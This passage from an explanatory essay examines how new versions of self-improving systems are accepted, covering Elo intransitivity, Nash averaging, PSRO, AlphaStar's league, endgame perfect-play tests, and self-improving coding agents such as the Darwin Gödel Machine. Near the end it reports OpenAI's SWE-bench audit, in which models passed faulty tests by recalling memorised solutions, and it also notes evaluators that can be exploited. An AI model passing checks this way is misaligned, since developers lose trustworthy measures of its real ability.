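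Ratings also depend on which other programs are in the rating list. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time, and someone adds a second copy of C. B now beats two opponents and A loses to two. If ratings are average log-odds, B ends up about 400 Elo points above A, even though A almost always beats it. Self-play programs save hundreds of near-copies of themselves, so a rating list made from their games can be distorted in this way.

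Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, avoids the problem by rating players against a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a random mixture of the players that no player in the table beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice gets a third of the weight. If a copy of scissors is added, the two copies split that third and the other weights stay the same. For the three Go programs, the mixture based on win rates is 62.5 per cent the value variant, 25 per cent Zen and 12.5 per cent the policy variant. The policy variant gets the least weight even though it had the highest average rating, which came mostly from beating Zen.

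A small change in the results can make the method's weights jump, and the mixture is guaranteed to be unbeatable only by players in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that a player which seems to lose to every other player may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents a more general method that is also unaffected by copies, and notes that Elo remains popular in machine learning despite its faults. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the two-part split to the preferences used to train language models.

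### Are real games cyclic near the top?

How much cycles matter in chess or Go depends on how common they are among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, where height is strength and width is the number of players who beat each other in cycles. They argue that an enjoyable game must reward practice but also allow different styles, and that style matters less as players improve. The bottom is narrow because few players lose to everyone.

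Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players. Each player begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identity number. The two opponents then check a prearranged table to see which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. No sensible player behaves like this. The proof shows that the rules of Go permit enormous cycles, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

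"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports experiments on noughts and crosses, a variant in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and Hex, Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 boards. The experiments used about 1,000 players per game, generated by varying the search depth and random seed, and some of these players tried to lose. The paper estimates the result of every pairing and uses these results to sort the players into layers. The top layer contains the players in the Nash mixture, a weighted mix of players that no single player beats on average. Those players are then removed, and the Nash mixture of the rest forms the next layer. This repeats until no players are left. In a purely transitive game with no ties, each layer holds one player, while rock-paper-scissors has a single layer of three.

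In all these games, the layers were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest play, but several games that theorists had invented for study did not follow this pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the layers kept growing towards the strongest play. Even on a 3 × 3 board, the strongest Go players needed some variety of style to be unbeatable.

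This is fair evidence for small games, though the sampling may account for part of the narrow top. In noughts and crosses, a search nine moves deep reaches the end of every game, so players that differ only in their random seed play identically, and the method removes duplicates. Czarnecki and colleagues also found the shape in a toy game when they included all 161 possible players, but they had designed the game to have that shape. Their only data from a large game came from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. They call that sample heavily skewed because AlphaStar's training had set later players to beat earlier ones.

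A perfect player cannot belong to a cycle, because no opponent beats it over a pair of games with colours swapped, so cycles must disappear at the very top level of Go. The experiments don't show how close to perfection a program has to be before cycles become rare.

### A pool of past versions

The simplest remedy is to use more opponents. DeepMind already did this when training the version of AlphaGo it described in 2016, whose policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. An acceptance test could likewise require a new version to average above 50 per cent against a pool of earlier versions, instead of only beating the current best. In the earlier example, the improving program averages 56 per cent against its last three versions, the unchanging one 50 and the declining one 44. With a long enough match, this test would accept only the improving program, whereas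 the gating match accepted all three.

The pool has to cover enough styles. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their tables of results. They started with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Small pools got stuck in cycles. Above a certain size, which depended on the game, almost all pools reached the strongest player. They also prove that if a pool contains a complete layer, any player that beats every member of the pool must belong to a higher layer. There is no simple way to know how large a pool must be without searching the whole game.

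Requiring a candidate to beat every opponent is stricter than requiring it to score above 50 per cent on average. A candidate that scores 60 per cent against nine opponents and 10 per cent against a tenth still averages 55 per cent, so an average can hide a serious weakness.

The main drawback of testing against several past versions is the number of extra games. If every candidate had played 400 games against each of ten past versions, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would have required 2.8 million test games, more than half the number it played for training. Splitting 400 games among the ten would require no extra games, but the margin of error against each opponent would be about 15 percentage points.

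### Policy-space response oracles

With an evenly weighted pool, a program plays many games against opponents that no longer matter. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that sets the weights from the results. PSRO keeps every player it has trained and a table of their results against each other. It uses the table to calculate a weighted mixture of these players, such as the Nash equilibrium, and trains a new player to do as well as possible against that mixture. It then adds the new player to the set, plays the missing pairings, and repeats the process.

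Several older methods differ from PSRO only in how they weight past players. If all the weight is on the latest player, each new player is trained to beat only the last version. Equal weights on all past players give fictitious play, a method from the 1950s. In a transitive game with one best player, the Nash mixture consists of that player alone, so PSRO behaves like self-play.

A newcomer is now accepted if it beats the mixture of existing players. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that such a player always adds something, because no blend of the existing players could reproduce its results. The newcomer doesn't replace any of them, and the final program picks a player at random from the mixture before each game. In rock-paper-scissors, the method stops making progress once it has found all three choices, since nothing beats their mixture.

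In a large game, however, training finds only approximately the best reply, so a player that beats the mixture may exist even if training doesn't find one. The mixture can also be a narrow test, since it leaves out opponents that get no weight. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every player in the set at least a small weight.

PSRO takes a lot of computation because each new player needs its own training run and a match against every player already in the set. A full table for AlphaGo Zero's 700 checkpoints would have 244,650 pairings. At 400 games each, that is about 98 million games, 20 times as many as the program played for training. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) identifies the same two computational burdens, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) shows that researchers are still trying to reduce them.

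Much of the benefit may come simply from keeping old players. Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods of this family on Colonel Blotto, giving each the same number of training steps. The final self-play version did worst. But when they kept every version self-play had produced and used the best mixture of them, the mixture slightly outperformed two of the other three methods. In a second game, also highly cyclic, the mixture still came last, though by a smaller margin.

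### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time without seeing everything their opponent does, and many strategies have a counter-strategy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league that included programs meant to find weaknesses in the others (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's three races. They played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against opponents that often beat them. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, so they could learn a trick that worked against those agents even if it failed against all others. Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. From time to time each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, and the exploiters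 periodically started over to find new strategies.

In league training, a main agent improves by performing well against the whole league, including opponents trained specifically to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. In a simplified experiment with one map and one race, plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate averaged only 46 per cent. Training against all past versions equally raised the lowest win rate to about 70 per cent, but the rating was 1,143. Combining self-play with extra games against difficult past opponents gave a lowest win rate of about 70 per cent and a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

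A gate based only on ratings would have found little difference between plain self-play and the combined method. A pool with equal weights would have prevented much of the forgetting but made the agent much weaker, probably because it would have spent so many games on opponents it had already surpassed.

The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised chips. Nine were exploiters, so three-quarters of the chips trained opponents for the main agents. Over time the main exploiters became less successful, and the Nash mixture of the league put most of its weight on recent players. Both suggest that the main agents were improving rather than cycling through the same strategies.

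AlphaStar was also rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players on the game's public server. It played there anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how well it would resist an opponent who played it repeatedly. Someone who studied one fixed version over many games might have found a weakness that all nine exploiters missed.

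## What do the rules of a game supply?

AlphaGo Zero's gating match needed no expert judge, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go they built into the program, so that readers can see what they would have to replace for it to learn another game. They list the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and its symmetries. The grid and symmetries mainly helped the network learn. The gating match relied on the rules and scoring, and on some unlisted features of the setting.

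### What makes a gating match trustworthy

The rules specify the legal moves in every position, and AlphaGo Zero could play any of them. Earlier Go programs excluded moves that fill a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are nearly always bad. AlphaGo Zero had to learn this from its games. A candidate in a gating match could therefore win only with legal moves, but programmers' opinions about good moves did not limit which ones it could try.

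The rules also work as a perfect simulator, so the program can compute exactly which position will follow any move it considers. A candidate that does well in the match is therefore good at Go itself, not just at an approximation of it.

In AlphaGo Zero, a game ended when both players passed or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. The program could then count the score, whatever the final position. Samuel's checkers program had to stop long games and estimate who was ahead, which made its results less reliable. AlphaGo Zero relied on such an estimate only when it resigned training games it expected to lose.

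Games between programs are also quick. At 0.4 seconds per move, a 250-move game takes less than two minutes. Many games can run at once, and a defeat does no damage. DeepMind could therefore play 400 games to decide whether to accept a single checkpoint.

The current best network is a useful opponent because it is about as strong as the candidate. Against an equal opponent, a gain of 35 Elo points brings about 20 extra wins in 400 games. If the opponent were 800 points weaker, the candidate would already win 99 per cent of its games, and the same gain would bring less than one extra win.

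The rules also keep the goal fixed during training. Even if every weight in the network changes, the same rule decides the winner, so a candidate can't pass by changing what counts as success.

### The scoring rule defines success

Computers score Go differently from people. Under Chinese rules, the players agree which stones are dead and remove them, then each counts their own stones and the empty points they surround. Tromp-Taylor scoring requires no agreement, so a program can apply it mechanically. It treats every stone left on the board as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour.

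Suppose Black surrounds a ten-point corner that contains one hopeless white stone. Human players would remove the stone and give Black ten points. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, White gets a point for the stone, and the nine empty points count for neither player because together they border both colours. The 11-point difference can reverse the result of a close game. Black can avoid it by capturing the stone before passing, which loses no points once no valuable moves remain elsewhere.

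Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training and inside the search, because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. They used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games. If those included the gating matches, each candidate was trained under one definition of a win and tested under another. The difference matters little for a program that captures dead stones before it passes, but a program that passes too early can lose a game it would have won under Chinese rules.

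A rule can also reward winning alone or winning by a larger margin. Programs like AlphaGo Zero treat all wins as equal, so they may give away points at the end of a game they are sure to win. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a program for the 9 × 9 board to maximise its margin instead. But they accepted a new network if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games, regardless of margin.

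The two goals can favour different moves. Suppose one move is certain to win by one point, while another has a 70 per cent chance of winning by 20 points and otherwise loses by 10. The second move has an average margin of 11 points, so a program trained on margins will choose it and lose three games in ten. In balanced positions, Leela Zero Score played for a larger lead when a narrow win was available, and it often lost as a result. Carlo Metta, a strong amateur, beat it by 14 games to 1.

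Pasqualini and colleagues stopped training at 1.4 million self-play games, after 40 rounds without an accepted candidate. Their best network won 48 per cent of its games against a version of SAI rated at about 3,000. SAI was trained on wins, and its training had produced versions rated well above that. In this run, a gate based on wins did not correct for training on margins, though a single run doesn't prove that such training must fail.

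### Chess endgames

A gating match compares players with each other, so it can't show how often both make mistakes. Measuring this requires positions with known answers. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post written less than two weeks after the AlphaZero preprint, proposed giving AlphaZero "an old-fashioned examination" on such positions. Chess endgame tablebases provide many of them, recording the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that ordinary chess programs find strong moves but usually can't guarantee that they are correct, while a program using a tablebase can play perfectly by looking up the answer.

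Even this standard depends on the rules. Some wins in the seven-piece endgame tables take more than 500 moves, and a chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of those wins might be draws in a real game.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They used every distinct legal position in which the player to move could turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They counted only such moves as mistakes, so a slower win was not a mistake. They compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one, each without search and with 400 simulations. The table combines their results for the six four-piece endgames, which cover 20.6 million positions.

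| Network | Self-play rating | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,717 | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 3,062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The higher-rated network was also much closer to perfect play, so in this case the progress measured by self-play was real. With search, it made one mistake in about 29,000 positions and none in the three-piece endgames.

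Without search, the strong network made more of its remaining mistakes in kinds of position with fewer examples. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4 per cent of positions are draws, and the network turned about 2 per cent of those draws into losses, roughly eight times its overall error rate in that endgame. In one position, the search preferred a drawing move to a winning one until it had run about 12,000 simulations, because the network overrated the position after the drawing move. Haque's 2021 thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the study to five-piece endgames.

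Even much more search may not correct a serious oversight. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a game against Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, even after searching more than a million positions. A conventional chess search would typically find that mate almost at once.

Programs with the same rating can make mistakes in different kinds of position. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, set both programs to a rating of 2,850 and tested their networks without search. In won endgames with a rook on each side, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.63 per cent of positions and Leela in 0.23 per cent. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in 0.26 per cent and Leela in 1.14 per cent. A match result would combine such differences into one number, weighted by how often each endgame arose.

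### Go endgames and Connect Four

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly by dividing the board into separate areas, evaluating each, and combining the results. They first tested KataGo's strong network and a weak one on 22 difficult published puzzles in which White can win by half a point. The strong network's self-play rating was about 6,390 points higher, which, taken literally, means it would almost never lose to the weak one. But with 100 visits per move, it found a winning move only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the weak network.

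More search helped the weak network steadily. The strong network improved at first and then got worse as the limit rose towards 102,400 visits, apparently because it couldn't tell winning moves from losing ones in some positions. In one puzzle, it missed the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits. The puzzles are much harder than typical endgames, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary play. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games against the solver when it started from mostly easier winning positions and used 500 visits per move.

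Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose the move that improved the position most. In one set of 345 positions, the strong network with 100 visits always found a winning move, but it found the best move by this standard only 74 per cent of the time. One would expect this from a program that learns mainly from wins and losses.

A program can be further from perfect play than its reputation suggests. When Romein and Bal solved awari, a game in which players move seeds around a board, they tested two leading programs that people had thought almost perfect. According to Husna and Müller, one program had chosen a correct move only 82 per cent of the time and the other only 87 per cent.

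In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program three times and checked its moves in 60 games against itself using an exact solver. The program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 per cent of the time, and every game contained at least one mistake. It matched the solver in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. The solver scores faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move could count as a mistake without changing the result. These error rates are therefore not comparable with Leela's.

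Kong and colleagues also measured how often a game's result differed from the correct result for a position. In 814 positions the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but that player went on to win from 117 of them, or 14 per cent. Self-play training would wrongly label all 117 as wins.

Adding the solver's preferred moves to the training targets raised the Connect Four figure to 84.9 per cent, but the program still did not play a perfect game. The same method worked better in Chomp, where players take turns removing part of a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the program now made no mistakes in 60 games from the normal start. But it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

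### Nim

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the right move in every legal position. A gating match can at most show that a program is a champion. Zhou and Riis studied the difference in Nim, where two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

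The winning rule depends on how many ones are in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that leaves an even number in every column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the sizes are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns have an odd number of ones, and removing the whole heap of nine makes every column even.

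Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They used a small recurrent network, which reads the board as a sequence, and collected 100 self-play games per round of training. They measured the value network by how often it correctly predicted who would win with perfect play.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy |
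|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50 per cent accuracy as random guessing, but most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. Unless they balanced their samples, a network that always predicted a win would have scored 90 per cent with five heaps and about 94 per cent with seven. The policy results are easier to interpret. The network's first choice was the right move far more often than a random choice would be with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven.

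The seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions nevertheless rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off. A program can win more games without learning the general rule by playing the last few moves better, where the search can reach the end of the game. Its rating then improves even though its network can't find the right move in most positions.

The rule for telling who is winning at Nim is hard to learn because it depends on whether numbers are odd or even. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is probably winning, whatever the rest of the board looks like. But in Nim, knowing all the heaps but one may give almost no information about who is winning. A network that has learned part of the pattern therefore benefits little from it and gives the search little guidance. Wrongly labelled wins from early games make the pattern even harder to find.

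A larger network or a different design might do better. Riis later proposed giving the network several recent positions instead of one, although Kong and colleagues found that this did not help in Chomp. But Nim has everything on AlphaGo Zero's list that a gating match needs: legal moves, a perfect simulator, a definite end and an undisputed winner. With these, a match can identify a better player even though training may not produce one.

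Zhou and Riis also describe a game in which a champion needs to know almost nothing. It starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, because the players can then only remove one counter at a time. A program that has memorised this opening move will always win when it starts. But if some of the single counters have already gone, it must work out whether an odd or even number remains, and a match from the normal start would never test that.

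### Strong play without proof

Nobody knows the correct value of most positions in chess and Go, but contradictions in a program's evaluations can still reveal errors. If a program gives different values to a position and its mirror image, at least one of them must be wrong. The same is true if its estimate changes after a player makes the only legal move. Matching values don't show that the program is right, because it may have made the same mistake twice. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests of this kind on 400,000 chess positions, using Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations.

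Deeper analysis can also expose errors. KataGo's opening books for the 9 × 9 board store its evaluations of millions of positions. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes books about 70 per cent larger than the 2024 release. Most of the opening lines that the earlier books considered draws were still draws, and the uploader knew of no major line that the new analysis had refuted. But many evaluations of side variations had changed a lot. In one line, a move that had looked bad now seemed to be a draw, though possibly a fragile one. Some deeper positions had changed from wins to losses.

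The stability of the main lines is good evidence that they are sound, but KataGo produced both the old and the new books. If it misjudges some type of position, both could contain the same error. Proving the lines sound would require an answer to every possible reply.

Ratings can't settle how close a program is to perfection either. *Truth From Zero?* estimates that perfect chess would rate no higher than 3,500 to 3,600. It argues that a slightly randomised version of a top program would score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any opponent, mostly through draws. The best program on its rating list was then rated 3,226, so a perfect player would rate at most about 300 to 380 points higher. A commenter, Peter Gerdes, objected that a player seeking the highest rating would try to make opponents go wrong, which perfect play doesn't require. If chess is a draw, a player that always preserves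 the draw but never sets its opponents problems is perfect, yet it may draw with weak opponents that an imperfect player would beat.

A match measures a player's strength only relative to its opponent. Two perfect Nim players who take turns to start will each win half their games, and so will two equally bad ones. If one of the bad players improves and wins 60 per cent, the match shows that it has become better against that opponent. Counting the mistakes it still makes requires a game, or part of one, that has been solved.

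## Does acceptance by score work outside games?

Outside games, a program usually has no opponent to beat, so developers give each new version a set of tasks and keep it if it scores better than the old one. This resembles a gating match, but the result depends on what marks the answers, which may be an exact check, a set of software tests, a crowd of voters or another AI system.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project uses a rule close to AlphaGo Zero's. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal essay, an AI agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model does better on a single validation measure. The agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 edits, which together cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11 per cent.

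Some of the 20 may have scored well by chance. If none of the edits had made any difference and the scores had varied only at random, about six would still have beaten every score before them. That is well below 20, and the improvements also held on a model twice as deep that was not used to choose them.

### Answers that a program can check

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the most favourable case. It keeps a population of programs that each attempt to solve a given problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. The system also preserves some variety, for example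 in the programs' length and complexity, so that one successful idea doesn't crowd out the others.

For many mathematical problems, an evaluator can determine with certainty which solution is better. If the task is to fit as many equal circles as possible into a square, a short program can check that no two circles overlap and none crosses the edge, and then count them.

Such a score is also absolute, unlike a match result. An arrangement of 41 circles beats one of 40 whoever found it, so the results can't form a cycle, and rival systems can be compared without playing each other. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

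The evaluator still has to measure what the user wants. If the circle checker did not test the edges, arrangements that hung over them would score best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints that would lead it to valid solutions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses such as scheduling work in data centres and speeding up matrix multiplication. A score may prove less in these uses, because a schedule that suits last month's jobs may not suit next month's, and a fast program that is correct on every test input may still fail on another.

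AlphaEvolve also has an easier task than a program that replaces itself. It only has to find a good solution, such as an arrangement of circles, while a program that replaces itself may need a successor that can also produce the next one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worth making. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, so confidence in a new version depends on how it has performed.

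The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which is a language model together with the code that gives it instructions and tools. The agent rewrites this code, but the language model's weights stay fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

Each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then tries ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents try 140 more, which makes their scores more accurate.

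A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent or any other agent. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent and whether it is the best agent at the end. Later versions don't all descend from a single current best.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass software tests that it can't see. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems used in the search, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

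On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, it rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some drop was to be expected, because the best agent had been picked for its score on those 50. If it solved 19 of them again, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29 per cent. That is still twice the first agent's rate, but the 38 per cent overstated the best agent's ability, much as a gating match overstates the strength of the networks that pass.

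Better evidence comes from tests outside the search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the first agent's 20 per cent.

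Many of these changes are easy to understand, unlike the changes in a Go network's weights. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose between them. A programmer could have guessed that both would help, but the acceptance rule didn't use such reasoning. A plausible new tool can also confuse a model that wasn't trained to use it.

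Two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their parents. A gate that required every version to improve on its parent would have rejected both, although the search might then have found another route. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without its archive, so that it always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. This did worse on both benchmarks, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

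That comparison sets an archive against something like AlphaZero's rule of always using the newest network, so it doesn't show how an archive compares with a gate. It does suggest why that rule may not work here. A language model's idea for a new feature isn't guided by search, as AlphaZero's updates were, and may do lasting damage.

### Does a good score make a good ancestor?

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. It tests agents on SWE-bench, which measures how well they repair other people's software, but then uses them to redesign coding agents. AlphaGo Zero did not need this assumption because it tested networks at playing Go and then used the winner to play more Go.

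Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first posted in October 2025, tested the assumption on completed runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and an earlier system, SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent). They compared each agent's own score with the best score that any of its descendants reached. They then tried a predictor based on the results of an agent's whole lineage in their own system. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

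| System and predictor | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, results of the lineage | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The highest of the four correlations for an agent's own score is 0.44, so the score accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in how well the agent's descendants do.

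The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a lineage by dividing the number of tasks that an agent and all its descendants have solved by the number they have tried. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved five of 20 each. The lineage has solved 22 of 60, or 37 per cent. Agent B solved eight of 20, but its children solved 11 and 14, so its lineage has solved 33 of 60, or 55 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as a parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses partly at random, so lineages with few results can still be selected.

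Wang and colleagues tested this predictor without counting the agent itself or the branch containing its best descendant, because including them would have put part of the answer into the estimate. But the three rows come from three different sets of agents. The correlations in the table also give more weight to estimates based on more task attempts. Without this weighting, the lineage correlation falls to 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.44, and rises to 0.87 on Polyglot.

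Noise in the scores may also explain part of the poor prediction. The score of an agent that solves half of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the agents' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, their measured scores could correlate at only about 0.6 with their descendants' results, even if true ability determined those results exactly. The scores these systems actually use are a poor guide to descendants' results, but it is less clear how well perfectly accurate scores would predict them.

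The new method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, had a small lead in final performance. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After up to 800 task attempts, the best agents solved 34 tasks for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA, which had run into repeated errors after 360 attempts. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. The difference in processor time was more noticeable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of that difference came from running more steps in parallel.

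In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 83, compared with 72 for the starting agent and 82 for a leading human-designed agent using the same language model. These results support their description of the agent as "human-level", but do not show that it is better than the human design.

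A lineage score rates an agent by its descendants, so it can't replace a gate on new agents, which have none yet. It helps decide later which archived agents deserve more attention, but only if the system has kept the ones that looked mediocre.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of searching but gave the agents more evidence about what to change, such as another lineage's attempt at the same task. The system raised an open model's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. With a stronger model, the same agent code reached 96.9 per cent. That leaves only seven of the 225 tasks unsolved, so further improvements would be hard to distinguish from luck.

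Another safeguard is to hide from the agent the tasks that decide whether a change is accepted. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system, AIDE², that accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. This makes it harder to fit changes to particular tasks, although even a hidden test, if used hundreds of times, will start to favour versions that happen to suit it.

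### Self-play with language models

Language models can also learn by playing games against themselves. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained small models this way on simple games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker, and reported that their scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks rose. The rules decided who won the games, but whether the gains carried over could be checked only against the benchmarks' answer keys, because a model that beats its earlier version at poker may not have improved at algebra.

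In other forms of self-play, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. The problems have no official answers, so something else must check the solutions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked such checks by reliability, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself. They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are most reliable, and that training on a model's own output works in code and mathematics but gets worse where nobody can check the answers. This is a reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison, and most of the papers were only months old.

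### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how much a result on the benchmark can depend on mistakes in the tests, even though a program runs them and nobody has to judge the code by eye. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each problem. For the audit it reports in the 2026 paper, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

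They found serious faults in 82 of these 138 problems, or 59.4 per cent. In 49 cases the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution using any other name failed. In 26 cases the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

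OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had found difficult, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4 per cent. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the original solution in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the name of a required setting from the software's release notes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more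 memorization of these projects.

The faults affect the Darwin Gödel Machine's results less. All its SWE-bench agents used the same language model, trained on the same solutions, so memorisation alone can't explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, many sound problems also remained unsolved. A problem that every agent fails doesn't change their order, though it leaves fewer problems that can separate them.

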